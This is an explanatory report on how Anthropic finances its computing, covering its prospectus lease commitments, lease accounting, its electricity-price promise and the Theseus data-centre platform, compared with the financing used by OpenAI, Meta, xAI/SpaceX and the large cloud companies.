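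Anthropic left its combined total blank in its first public prospectus, on 26 October, so reporters had to choose their own. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven contracts for computing services and equipment. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) uses a narrower group of suppliers and lists $161.2 billion in equipment leases with Broadcom separately. The $630 billion covers service and equipment contracts, so it does not measure what Anthropic owes for buildings.

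The Broadcom figure also suggests that much of the $321.4 billion could be for chips, although some of the Broadcom leases may have started before 30 June or been added later. An estimate of Anthropic's rented data centre space based on the $321.4 billion would probably be far too high.

Adding the debts of Anthropic's suppliers to its own obligations would count the same obligations twice. Anthropic's rent for those chips repays the special-purpose vehicle's $35 billion of debt. Similarly, when Anthropic gives Broadcom a note instead of paying rent in cash, the loan replaces the rent it owed.

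The headline totals can also leave out spending that Anthropic expects, such as its further purchase of Google's chips from 2028.

### What $900.9 billion would look like on a balance sheet

The liability that Anthropic eventually records will differ from the $900.9 billion, which includes payments for services that will never become lease liabilities. The figure also adds up future payments without discounting them, while a lease liability is a present value.

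EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year, and almost all of the rest by 2045. If the payments were spread evenly within each period, they would be worth about $600 billion today at a 7% discount rate. That is still about four times the cash, investments and available credit Anthropic had at the end of September.

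Discounting reduces chip leases much less than building leases because chip leases are shorter. At a 7% discount rate, $100 billion paid in equal amounts has a present value of $82 billion if spread over five years and $53 billion if spread over 20. Chip leases will therefore make up a larger share of Anthropic's recorded liabilities than of its headline commitments.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, so the $900.9 billion total may have changed before the share sale.

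### Is Theseus in the figures?

Theseus is almost certainly not part of the $321.4 billion, because that figure is for 30 June and the partners announced the platform on 10 August. Any Theseus lease would be in the amounts Anthropic added later. But an agreement to look for sites together would not normally create a rent commitment, so those amounts may not include any for Theseus either.

It is unclear whether Anthropic names Theseus anywhere in its prospectus, which runs to more than 400 pages. Rijo's list of the contracts Anthropic filed as exhibits includes a chip lease and two office leases but no agreement with Theseus. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the Hawesville lease, which TeraWulf had already disclosed.

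Outsiders know about Hawesville mainly because TeraWulf is a listed company and had to report such a large contract. Theseus belongs to private funds and GIC, which have no similar duty to publish its leases. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's suppliers tend to name Anthropic in their filings when its contract is large compared with their revenue. A Theseus contract would easily be large enough, but Theseus may never file anything. The first sign of a Theseus lease could be a larger total in the notes to Anthropic's accounts that doesn't name the landlord.

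Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company should provide more detail. Anthropic's auditor will have to identify any matters that were especially difficult to judge, which it did not have to do for the prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors expects long leases and the chip vehicle to be among the hardest to judge.

### How credit analysts count leases

Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P generally add a company's recorded lease liabilities, from both operating and finance leases, to its debt. They do this because a tenant that stops paying rent can lose the buildings it needs to earn money, much as a borrower can lose its collateral.

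They also adjust earnings. Suppose a company has $10 billion of bonds, earns $5 billion a year before rent, interest, tax and depreciation, and pays $800 million a year under the operating lease in the example. A simple calculation deducts the rent from earnings and ignores the lease liability, so debt is 2.4 times earnings. An analyst who treats the lease as debt adds $7.3 billion to the bonds and puts the rent back into earnings. Debt is then 3.5 times earnings, which makes the company look noticeably weaker.

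Before ASC 842, analysts had to estimate a company's debt from operating leases. A common rule of thumb was to multiply the annual rent by eight, which would give $6.4 billion in this example. Analysts can now start from the liability the company reports, but that depends on the discount rate the company uses. The liability in the example is $8.3 billion at 5% and $6.1 billion at 10%. A company with poor credit must use a high rate, so it records a smaller liability than a company with good credit and an identical lease. To compare the two, an analyst might recalculate both liabilities at the same rate.

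Renting may do little to make Anthropic look less indebted once a data centre opens. If Anthropic built a $10 billion data centre with $7.5 billion of loans and $2.5 billion of cash, its debt minus its cash would rise by $10 billion. Renting the same data centre would add $7.3 billion if the rent were $800 million a year, or $10.9 billion if it were $1.2 billion a year.

The advantage is larger during construction, when an owner's debt grows but a tenant's lease liability is still zero. Standard debt ratios usually leave out leases that have not commenced, although an analyst can add them to a forecast. Anthropic's signed leases are so large that a ratio based only on its current balance sheet would be a poor guide to its debts in 2028.

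Take-or-pay cloud contracts are harder to classify. They do not usually count as debt, because the provider still has to deliver the computing. But Anthropic cannot easily get out of the minimum payments, and in a bad year it would have to make them from the same cash it uses for rent and interest. An analyst who counted every lease but ignored these contracts would miss at least $276.2 billion of commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

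Rating agencies count leases as debt, so each new building lease adds to the debt that Anthropic must convince them it can carry. Renting more data centres could therefore delay the investment-grade rating that would let Anthropic rent without Google's help.

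## What does Anthropic pay for besides rent, and what does it control?

Anthropic has promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that the Theseus data centres cause. The tenant of a data centre building normally also pays for its own power and computing equipment, plus the building's running costs if the lease is triple-net. The tenant usually controls what happens inside the building during the lease. The owner decides when to sell the building, how to borrow against it and who uses it after the lease ends.

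### The electricity promise

Anthropic made the promise on 11 February 2026, six months before it announced Theseus. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, described it as a commitment to cover the full cost of the electricity its data centres use. The promise goes further than that, because Anthropic offered to pay costs that would otherwise reach other customers. Anthropic made three commitments about prices:

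- **Grid upgrades.** It will pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly electricity charges.
- **New supply.** It will "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match its data centres' needs.
- **Price rises.** Where that generation is not yet running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the effect.

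The first commitment is firm, but the second is only a promise to try. The third is meant to protect consumers if new power plants are late. Anthropic also said it was investing in systems that reduce its data centres' power use when demand on the grid peaks.

### How a data centre raises household bills

The University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center describes two ways that data centres raise electricity bills. First, a utility may have to build power lines and substations for a data centre and spread the cost across all its customers. In seven states served by the grid operator PJM, customers are paying for $4.4 billion of such upgrades from 2022 to 2024. Second, data centres increase demand in the wholesale market, where utilities buy electricity from power plants. More expensive plants then have to run, which raises the price for every buyer.

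In *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, Willison cites a Bloomberg analysis that found that wholesale electricity in areas near data centres cost up to 267% more than five years earlier. Other causes, such as fuel prices, may explain part of the increase.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a region's one million households use 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year and its businesses use 16 million. A new 500-megawatt data centre adds 4 million. The utility spends $600 million on grid upgrades and recovers $60 million a year from all customers, in proportion to their use. The extra demand also raises the wholesale price from $50 to $53 per megawatt-hour.

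| Cause | Increase per megawatt-hour | Yearly cost to an average household | Yearly cost to all customers except the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | $2 | $20 | $52m |
| Higher wholesale price | $3 | $30 | $78m |
| Total | $5 | $50 | $130m |

*Illustrative figures.*

If Anthropic covered the whole increase, it would pay $130 million a year on top of its own electricity bill. That is a sixth of the building's annual rent, which would be about $780 million at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate and a rent of 12% of cost. If Anthropic covered only households' share of the increase, it would pay $50 million a year. Anthropic refers to "consumers" and "ratepayers" without defining either, so it is unclear whether businesses would receive anything.

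The cost of grid upgrades is fairly easy to check, because the utility knows what it built and why. The effect on wholesale prices is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data centre. If Anthropic's experts estimated an increase of $1 instead of $3, its payment for the wholesale increase would fall from $78 million to $26 million. Anthropic also has not explained how it would get the money to customers.

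A data centre can also lower customers' bills by sharing the cost of the existing network. An agreement between Amazon and the utility Entergy in Mississippi will bring customers roughly $2 billion in benefits, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026).

### Why the stronger promise covers Theseus

Anthropic makes the commitments "directly" when it works with partners to develop data centres for its own workloads. When it leases capacity in existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The weaker wording probably applies to much of the computing it rents from cloud companies and SpaceX.

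Anthropic leases the Theseus sites but will help to develop them for its own use. It makes sense to distinguish this from leasing an existing building, because a new data centre adds demand to the grid, and a company involved from the start can influence its location and power supply. A tenant that moves into an existing building has less influence and may use no more power than the previous tenant did.

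The August announcement settled the question by applying the promise to "these sites". It described the promise as "in line with" the February commitments but mentioned only the price increases, so it is less clear whether Anthropic must also bring new power generation online for each site or reduce power use at peak times.

### Who checks the calculation?

The Next Web objects that no outside auditor or regulator verifies Anthropic's calculation. It adds that the promise covers price rises caused by particular sites, not the strain that many data centres together put on a grid. If several companies build in the same region, each could blame the others for most of the increase.

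Anthropic's plan to involve utilities and outside experts partly answers the first objection. But the company has not promised to name the experts, publish their method or accept their estimate, and a utility that wants a large new customer is not neutral. State regulators usually review the rates of investor-owned utilities, so they may check who pays for grid upgrades, but not necessarily Anthropic's estimate of its effect on wholesale prices.

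Anthropic also mentions the promise in its prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements there, but that would not give a household any right to compensation.

The White House has a similar voluntary scheme. Trump (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, announced on 4 March that seven technology companies had accepted its terms. Anthropic was not one of them. In late November, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as signatories, but still not Anthropic, nor Theseus, TeraWulf, Hut 8 or Fluidstack.

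| | Anthropic's promise | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Pay for all upgrades needed to connect | Pay for all new delivery upgrades |
| New power | Work to bring new generation online | Build, bring or buy new supply, and pay its full cost |
| Effect on wholesale prices | Estimate and cover it until new generation is running | No separate payment |
| Power the company does not use | Not mentioned | Pay for it anyway |
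| Times of shortage | Reduce power use at peak times | Make backup generators available where possible |

Anthropic's promise protects consumers better against higher wholesale prices, but the pledge protects them better if a data centre closes early. In the example, the utility needs at least ten years to recover the $600 million. If Anthropic left after five years and its contract with the utility had no minimum payment, other customers might have to pay the rest.

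Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that energy experts doubt the pledge will do much for households, and that critics object that it is voluntary. Other sceptics asked how anyone could enforce it when state regulators and companies that buy and sell electricity set the price. The White House replies that governors, utilities and developers have now signed too, and that the signatories cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. SAFE, an energy policy group, agrees that adding them makes the pledge more realistic.

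However, more signatures do not make the pledge enforceable. Rules from state regulators would be enforceable, and the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) notes that state and regional authorities are already acting on their own. How well the pledge protects people near a Theseus site may therefore depend largely on which state the site is in.

### Power contracts in the prospectus

Anthropic's 20-year power arrangements are separate from its promise to consumers. They have uncapped fuel costs and, according to Global Data Center Hub's report on the prospectus, take-or-pay payments. These terms help developers finance new power plants because Anthropic bears the risk of rising fuel prices.

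That risk could be large. If on-site gas generators supplied all 4 million megawatt-hours in the earlier example, they would burn roughly 32 million MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a year. At $4 per MMBtu, the fuel would cost $128 million. If the price doubled to $8, Anthropic would pay the entire extra $128 million.

On-site generation can reduce the need for grid upgrades, but it makes Anthropic dependent on pipelines. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, quotes its warning to investors of "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply". That competition could also raise household heating bills, which the promise does not cover. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* relays accounts of developers damaging turbines because they lack the expertise to run them.

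Anthropic's promise of new power generation does not require that power to be low-carbon. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that Anthropic is relying on gas for its coming data centres and has said little about the effect on the climate.

Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a contract to buy power held by an American colocation provider, a company that rents out space in its data centres. If the provider fails to pay for the power, Anthropic must pay up to that limit. Anthropic is supporting a supplier's credit here, as Google supports Anthropic's at Hawesville.

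The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had also agreed to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, for about $3.4 billion. That is seven times what Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar, and they should become available within two years. Anthropic did not buy OnePWR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

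Under Anthropic Direct, partners normally secure the power. If the report is right, Anthropic is willing to commit its own money to hard-to-get equipment even though it rents the buildings. It could offer the generators to a landlord whose site has no grid connection. Whether it will keep them or transfer them to its landlords is not public.

None of these arrangements is known to apply to Theseus, and the partners have not explained how they will power its sites.

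### What a tenant can control

A tenant's rights depend on its lease, and a company that rents a whole data centre can negotiate far more rights than one that rents a few racks. None of Theseus's leases is public.

| | Ordinary practice for a large building lease | What is known about Theseus |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The landlord often has the site already | The partners will identify sites together |
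| Design | The tenant sets requirements and approves major changes | Each site will be purpose-built for Anthropic |
| Chips | The tenant chooses, within the limits of power and cooling | Not disclosed |
| Physical security | The tenant controls the computer halls, and the landlord has limited access | Not disclosed, though Theseus will operate the sites |
| Expansion and renewal | The tenant has only the options it negotiates | Not disclosed |
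| Sale and refinancing | The owner decides, sometimes within agreed limits | Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the platform |
| Use after the lease | The owner decides | Not disclosed |

The tenant has the most control over the design before construction, when it can specify how much power each rack receives, how the building cools the chips and how much backup equipment to install. Later changes are expensive and usually need the landlord's consent.

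Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software to divide its work among different makers' chips, so in a flexible building it could install whichever chips were cheapest or easiest to get.

Physical security is especially important to a frontier AI developer, because someone with access to its machines might be able to steal a trained model. A tenant can usually install its own locks, cameras and guards around the computer halls. The landlord's staff still need access to power and cooling equipment, so the lease should specify who may enter, who checks their backgrounds and when Anthropic must escort them. Under a cloud contract, the provider normally controls the building and who enters it.

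An expansion right might let Anthropic rent the next building on a campus before the landlord offers it to anyone else. A renewal option lets a tenant stay after the first term, but if the new rent is set at the market rate, the tenant has no protection against a sharp increase.

### What it gives up

The owners can normally sell the building with the lease in place, and the buyer becomes the new landlord. Macquarie's funds sold Aligned after eight years, so Anthropic could have a different landlord well before a 20-year lease ended. Anthropic could ask for the right to make the first offer, or to block a sale to a competitor. These restrictions would reduce the number of possible buyers, so the owners might want more rent in exchange.

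Owners also benefit if they refinance at a lower interest rate. In the earlier $10 billion example, replacing the $7 billion loan at 6.5% with one at 5.5% would initially save $70 million a year in interest. The rent would stay the same unless the lease required the owner to share the saving. Refinancing could also bring in lenders that Anthropic did not choose. Large tenants therefore usually ask lenders to agree to continue the lease if they take over the building.

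When the lease and any renewals end, the owners can rent the building to one of Anthropic's rivals. Under its electricity promise, Anthropic will have paid for the grid upgrades needed to connect the site, and those upgrades could help the owners charge the next tenant more.

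## How do other frontier AI developers pay for computing?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has mostly used data centres that other companies own. Meta builds and owns many of its data centres but has brought in investors to own 80% of two new campuses, which Meta will rent. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, builds its own data centres and rents computing to Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon pay for much of their construction with their own cash and by selling bonds, but are also signing more leases.

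Theseus most resembles a campus in Abilene, Texas, where infrastructure investors own the buildings and Oracle rents them to supply OpenAI.

### OpenAI and the chain at Abilene

Stargate is a programme of AI data centres backed by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. CoStar reports that in January 2025 they announced plans to spend $500 billion on it. Companies and their lenders are paying for Stargate, although Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) calls it a "federal government initiative".

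Abilene is its flagship site. Several companies stand between the land and OpenAI:

1. The investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure and the developer Crusoe own the campus through a joint venture.
2. JPMorgan arranged construction loans for the venture.
3. Oracle, a software and cloud company, rents all eight buildings for 15 years.
4. Oracle buys the chips that go into them.
5. OpenAI buys the computing from Oracle.

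The partners first set up a $3.4 billion venture, with a $2.3 billion loan, to build 206 megawatts of data centre capacity. They then enlarged the project to $15 billion and 1.2 gigawatts, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* reports a second loan, of $7.1 billion, for the other six buildings.

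TechSpot's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia chips* puts JPMorgan's loans at $9.6 billion in total, slightly more than the sum of the two loans. On that figure, debt covers 64% of the cost, and the owners had to find about $5.4 billion elsewhere. They have far more of their own money at stake than Hut 8 has at River Bend, where debt covers 95%.

The buildings cost about $12.5 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $13 billion. Oracle plans to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips, which would add $33 billion per gigawatt. As at Hawesville, the landlord pays the smaller share of the total cost.

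TechSpot names OpenAI as the tenant, but The Decoder, a technology news site, and CommercialSearch name Oracle. Kirkland & Ellis, which advised Blue Owl, describes the tenant as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler", meaning a very large cloud company. That description fits Oracle but not OpenAI, so Oracle almost certainly holds the lease.

Having Oracle in the middle helps both the landlord and OpenAI. The landlord's lenders can rely on rent from a long-established company, and OpenAI gets a large data centre without having to convince those lenders that it is creditworthy. In exchange, OpenAI presumably pays Oracle a profit margin, and Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI doesn't pay its bills. If OpenAI's contract is shorter than 15 years, Oracle will also have to find another use for the buildings.

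OpenAI had a practical reason to accept this. According to The Decoder, it had relied entirely on Microsoft's data centres and was unhappy with how much capacity it could get.

### What OpenAI has announced, and what has money behind it

Stargate's partners planned to spend $500 billion but had not raised most of it when they announced the project. The developers of its first site, in Abilene, had already begun building in June 2024, seven months before the announcement.

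| Project | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate as a whole | $500bn | Announced in January 2025 |
| Abilene, buildings | $15bn | Leased to Oracle and funded |
| Abilene, chips | About $40bn | Purchase planned by Oracle |
| Georgia, 3.2 gigawatts | At least $30bn, before chips | Announced, with the sources of money not disclosed |
| Ohio, 10 gigawatts | Up to $500bn of debt | Under discussion in summer 2026 |

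Abilene's buildings and chips together come to $55 billion, or 11% of the Stargate figure. OpenAI has other sites, so this doesn't cover everything it has funded, but it gives an idea of how much smaller the amount backed by signed leases and closed loans can be than the amount announced.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the last two projects. OpenAI plans to lead the design and financing of the Georgia data centre itself, hoping to build faster and more cheaply. It should open in 2028. The $30 billion is about $9 billion per gigawatt, near the bottom of Cleary Gottlieb's range for buildings.

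OpenAI therefore seems to be taking more control of its data centres, as Anthropic is with Anthropic Direct. However, OpenAI could lead the financing without owning the buildings, by putting them in a company that outside investors own.

### Finance from chip suppliers

The Ohio plan would depend heavily on Nvidia. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a guarantee from Nvidia of up to $250 billion, half of the project's possible debt, and would buy Nvidia's chips in return. The guarantee would be about five times the maximum Google had committed, as of the end of September, to cover for all its tenants.

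A $250 billion debt guarantee would be large even for Nvidia. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Nvidia's market value fell from $5.54 trillion on 9 October to about $3.71 trillion on 17 November. The guarantee would equal nearly 7% of the lower figure. Nvidia could still guarantee debt after a sharp fall in its shares, but lenders would probably look harder at a promise from a supplier whose own business depends on AI spending.

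Nvidia would help for much the same reason as Google, since OpenAI would spend much of the borrowed money on Nvidia's chips. The Ohio plan would cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt, a figure that only makes sense if it includes computing equipment.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a deal in October 2025 that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. The shares become available in stages as OpenAI buys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. OpenAI can sell the shares to pay for computing, so the deal works somewhat like a discount.

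In its deal with Anthropic, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic will buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips. The companies planned to have the chips running in 2027 but had not chosen the data centres. Theseus is unlikely to have a building ready by then. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* cites a Wall Street Journal report that AMD might also guarantee some of the debt for later data centres. If so, AMD could do for a Theseus building what Google does at Hawesville, though nobody has suggested that it will.

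OpenAI may need its suppliers more than Anthropic does. Barmann reports that OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public, probably until 2027, while Anthropic completed its sale in November. However, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its last funding round, so it could probably still raise a lot of money privately.

### How Meta sold most of Hyperion

Meta had already begun building its Hyperion data centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, when it brought in an outside owner. In October 2025, it announced a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). The venture will spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta has to pay for the chips separately.

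Meta contributed its land and unfinished buildings to the venture, and Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion. When the deal closed, the venture paid Meta about $3 billion to bring the two sides' contributions into line with their ownership shares. If $7 billion bought 80%, Meta's 20% was worth about $1.75 billion, which implies that the land and buildings were worth about $4.75 billion before the payment.

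Meta must still pay a fifth of the development cost, about $5.4 billion, but without a partner it would have had to pay the full $27 billion.

Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its share. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg text reposted on invest24. The total exceeds Blue Owl's 80% share of the development cost, which is $21.6 billion. Interest probably explains much of the difference, because the debt costs about $1.8 billion a year at 6.58% and the leases do not begin until 2029.

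### Short leases and a long guarantee

Meta's leases at Hyperion last four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. According to Bisnow, large cloud companies rarely sign for less than ten years. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* quotes Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, as saying that such partnerships give Meta "flexibility to evaluate every four years what our ongoing compute needs are".

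Meta reported an initial four-year rent commitment of $12.31 billion in its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, which would not be enough to repay $27 billion of debt. The rent averages $3.1 billion a year, or about 11% of the campus's cost, similar to the first year's rent at River Bend. At the same rate, 20 years of rent would come to about $62 billion.

Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operations. The guaranteed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the campus's value and the guaranteed amount.

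For example, suppose Meta left the whole campus after four years, when the guaranteed amount had fallen to $26 billion and the campus was worth $16 billion. Meta would owe the venture $10 billion on top of the $12.3 billion of rent it had paid. It would have spent over $22 billion to use a $27 billion campus for four years, without counting any loss on its own 20% stake. If the campus was still worth $26 billion or more, Meta could leave without paying anything under the guarantee. *These figures are illustrative, except for the rent and the development cost.*

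Meta's flexibility is worth most, then, when another company wants the buildings. If nobody does, leaving is expensive.

The guarantee gives lenders much of the security they would normally get from a long lease. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a "heated bidding war" to provide the debt. The debt received an A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own AA−.

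### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

A special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side borrowed the $27 billion, not Meta. Meta would still have had to include the debt in its accounts if it controlled its venture with Blue Owl and shared in the venture's gains or losses.

Meta shares in Hyperion's gains and losses through its stake and its guarantee. But it leaves the venture out of its consolidated accounts because it concluded that it does not control the most important decisions, which it identified as finding new tenants and selling properties. Meta reached this conclusion even though it manages the construction and the property and will be the tenant of every building.

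Meta's Hyperion leases will not appear on its balance sheet before 2029. After that, Meta will count only the first four years of rent unless it is reasonably certain to renew. It has also recorded no liability for the guarantee, because it considers a payment unlikely. At the end of March 2026, the only large item for Hyperion on Meta's balance sheet was its $2.37 billion stake.

| Part of Meta's exposure to Hyperion, March 2026 | Amount |
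|---|---|
| Value of its stake | $2.4bn |
| Rent for the initial leases | $12.3bn |
| Money it still expects to put in | $3.3bn |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | About $28bn |
| Maximum exposure to loss | $46.0bn |

*Meta published every figure except the $3.3 billion, which is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.*

The judgement about control is debatable. Finding new tenants matters a great deal if Meta is likely to leave, but hardly at all if it stays for 20 years. In that case, how Meta builds and runs the campus could matter more. Long-term renewal would also put more rent on the balance sheet. Meta's accounting therefore depends on a real chance that it will leave, but it can record no liability for the guarantee only if leaving is unlikely to cost it much. Both can be true only if the campus would probably keep most of its value without Meta.

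Meta's auditor, EY, drew attention to this judgement in its report on the 2025 accounts. Such a note can appear in a report that approves the accounts, so gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) goes too far in calling it a warning.

The campus has also grown beyond the original deal. Bisnow described an initial capacity of two gigawatts, while Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes five gigawatts of computing equipment. The venture's $27 billion cannot pay for all five gigawatts, and its terms may not apply to the rest.

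### A more expensive repeat in El Paso

Meta used this structure again in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock will own 80%, and Meta will own 20%. The campus will cost about $14 billion, according to Milbank (2026), which advised the banks that sold the bonds.

Meta said it would contribute land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion and receive about $1 billion back, while BlackRock would put in $4.9 billion. Each lease again lasts four years, with four options to extend, and Meta again guarantees the residual value. In March, Meta had set aside $1.48 billion of data centre assets to contribute to a partner. Those were probably the El Paso assets, which would have grown in value as construction continued.

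Lenders wanted a higher return this time. The venture sold $12.55 billion of bonds at 7.5%, compared with 6.58% for Hyperion, and the margin over ten-year US government bonds was 2.875 percentage points, up from 2.25. The higher rate adds about $115 million a year in interest, which the venture will have to recover mainly through Meta's rent.

Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) links the higher yields to a "maturity mismatch" in AI data centre debt. Meta has committed to only four years of rent at a time, while lenders wait much longer to be repaid. Meta's guarantee reduces that risk but does not remove it, because the payment is capped and conditional. General interest rates and the amount of AI debt already on sale could also explain part of the increase.

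Theseus would have to borrow in this more demanding market. If lenders charge 7.5% interest for buildings that Meta will use, they might charge more for a project backed only by Anthropic's promise to pay, although a longer lease would help lower the rate.

### What the $279 billion covers

At 30 June 2026, Meta had signed $278.99 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $182.88 billion three months earlier. This is Meta's best-known lease figure, but it has little to do with Hyperion. BTW Media reports that the leases cover data centres, space in data centres shared with other tenants, and some network equipment. They start between late 2026 and 2036 and last from just over a year to 30 years.

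The initial Hyperion leases came to $12.31 billion in March, which would be about 4% of the June total. The rest is mostly rent that Meta has promised to other landlords.

Meta's $279 billion of leases were never on its balance sheet, because the landlords had not yet handed over the property. The Next Web wrongly wrote that Meta had "shifted" them off it. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* correctly treats the figure as separate from the lease liabilities that Meta already records. The eventual liabilities will be smaller than $279 billion, because that figure is undiscounted.

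In July, Meta signed about $68 billion of additional data centre leases that start in 2027 and 2028 and last 18 to 20 years. Sean (2026) calculates in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that Meta's total rose 27.5% in the quarter ending in September, which would bring it to about $356 billion.

Meta's four-year leases attract more attention, but the July leases matter for the comparison with Theseus because they commit Meta to renting buildings for almost two decades.

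On the same date in June, Anthropic had committed even more than Meta, with $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started, although much of that may be for chips. The two companies' obligations are similar in size, but Meta has much more revenue to pay them with. Its revenue was $56.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, while Anthropic's was $16.3 billion in the first six.

Meta owns data centres and equipment as well as using leases and partners. In March 2026 it owned $106 billion of servers and network equipment and $59 billion of buildings, at cost, and had another $61 billion of construction under way. It also owed nearly $59 billion on its own long-term bonds. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists a further $237.7 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and buildings.

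Even so, Meta has had to look for more equity. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported in October that Meta planned a new class of non-voting shares, which would raise cash while protecting Mark Zuckerberg's control. By the end of the month Meta was selling $35 billion of stock as part of a $60 billion plan, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Besides its AI spending, Meta had to cover an $18 billion legal settlement it had agreed to with nearly all US states.

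### xAI and SpaceX

xAI began by building its own data centre. It opened Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and said that the work took 122 days. That is much faster than starting on empty land, partly because the building already existed. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now controls its data centres.

xAI used outside money for some of the chips. In October 2025 it was raising $20 billion through a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to xAI, according to Bloomberg's reporting, part of which invest24 also reposted. The plan was for up to $7.5 billion of equity, some of it from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion of debt. xAI would rent the chips for five years, and the lenders could take the chips if it stopped paying.

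xAI's vehicle would resemble the one that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, but equity was to supply 37.5% of its financing, compared with only about 2% in Anthropic's. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt in Anthropic's deal, whereas Nvidia was to invest in xAI's vehicle but, as far as is known, not guarantee its loans. Without a guarantor, lenders wanted the owners to put in much more money, which would absorb losses before the loans did.

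SpaceX has more ways to raise money than xAI had alone. It sold shares to the public in June 2026 at a valuation of more than $1.7 trillion, Barmann reports, and its market value peaked at $2.3 trillion in October.

SpaceX also earns money by renting data centre capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. At December's rate, Anthropic's payments would come to about $37 billion a year, almost twice the $20 billion chip financing. That is before SpaceX pays for power, staff and equipment.

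Because SpaceX controls the whole data centre, it can rent out any computing xAI doesn't need at the market price and keep the proceeds. Anthropic could do something similar in a Theseus building only if the lease let it sublet and it had chips there. But SpaceX has also put far more of its own money at risk, and it will have to replace the chips if it wants to keep charging high prices.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

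The three largest cloud companies have traditionally built and owned their data centres. Their existing businesses produce large amounts of cash, and they can borrow cheaply by selling bonds in their own names, without a guarantor. They can keep the buildings for as long as they like and move computing between their own products and their customers.

That model is under some strain. Alphabet's capital expenditure has exceeded its cash from operations in 2026, so it had to cover the gap from savings, borrowing or new shares. Demand is also outpacing construction. Second Order by TKN reports that Amazon's cloud business says it has sold all its capacity into 2028.

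All three companies are therefore renting more. Sean calculates that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together hold about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started. Alphabet's share grew by 53.2% in one quarter, to $130.5 billion. Subtracting Alphabet's and Meta's shares leaves roughly $820 billion for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

Microsoft's leases start between its 2027 and 2034 financial years, and Oracle's by its 2029 financial year.

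The totals include up to several decades of payments, while capital expenditure is what a company spends in a single period, so the totals do not mean that renting has replaced ownership.

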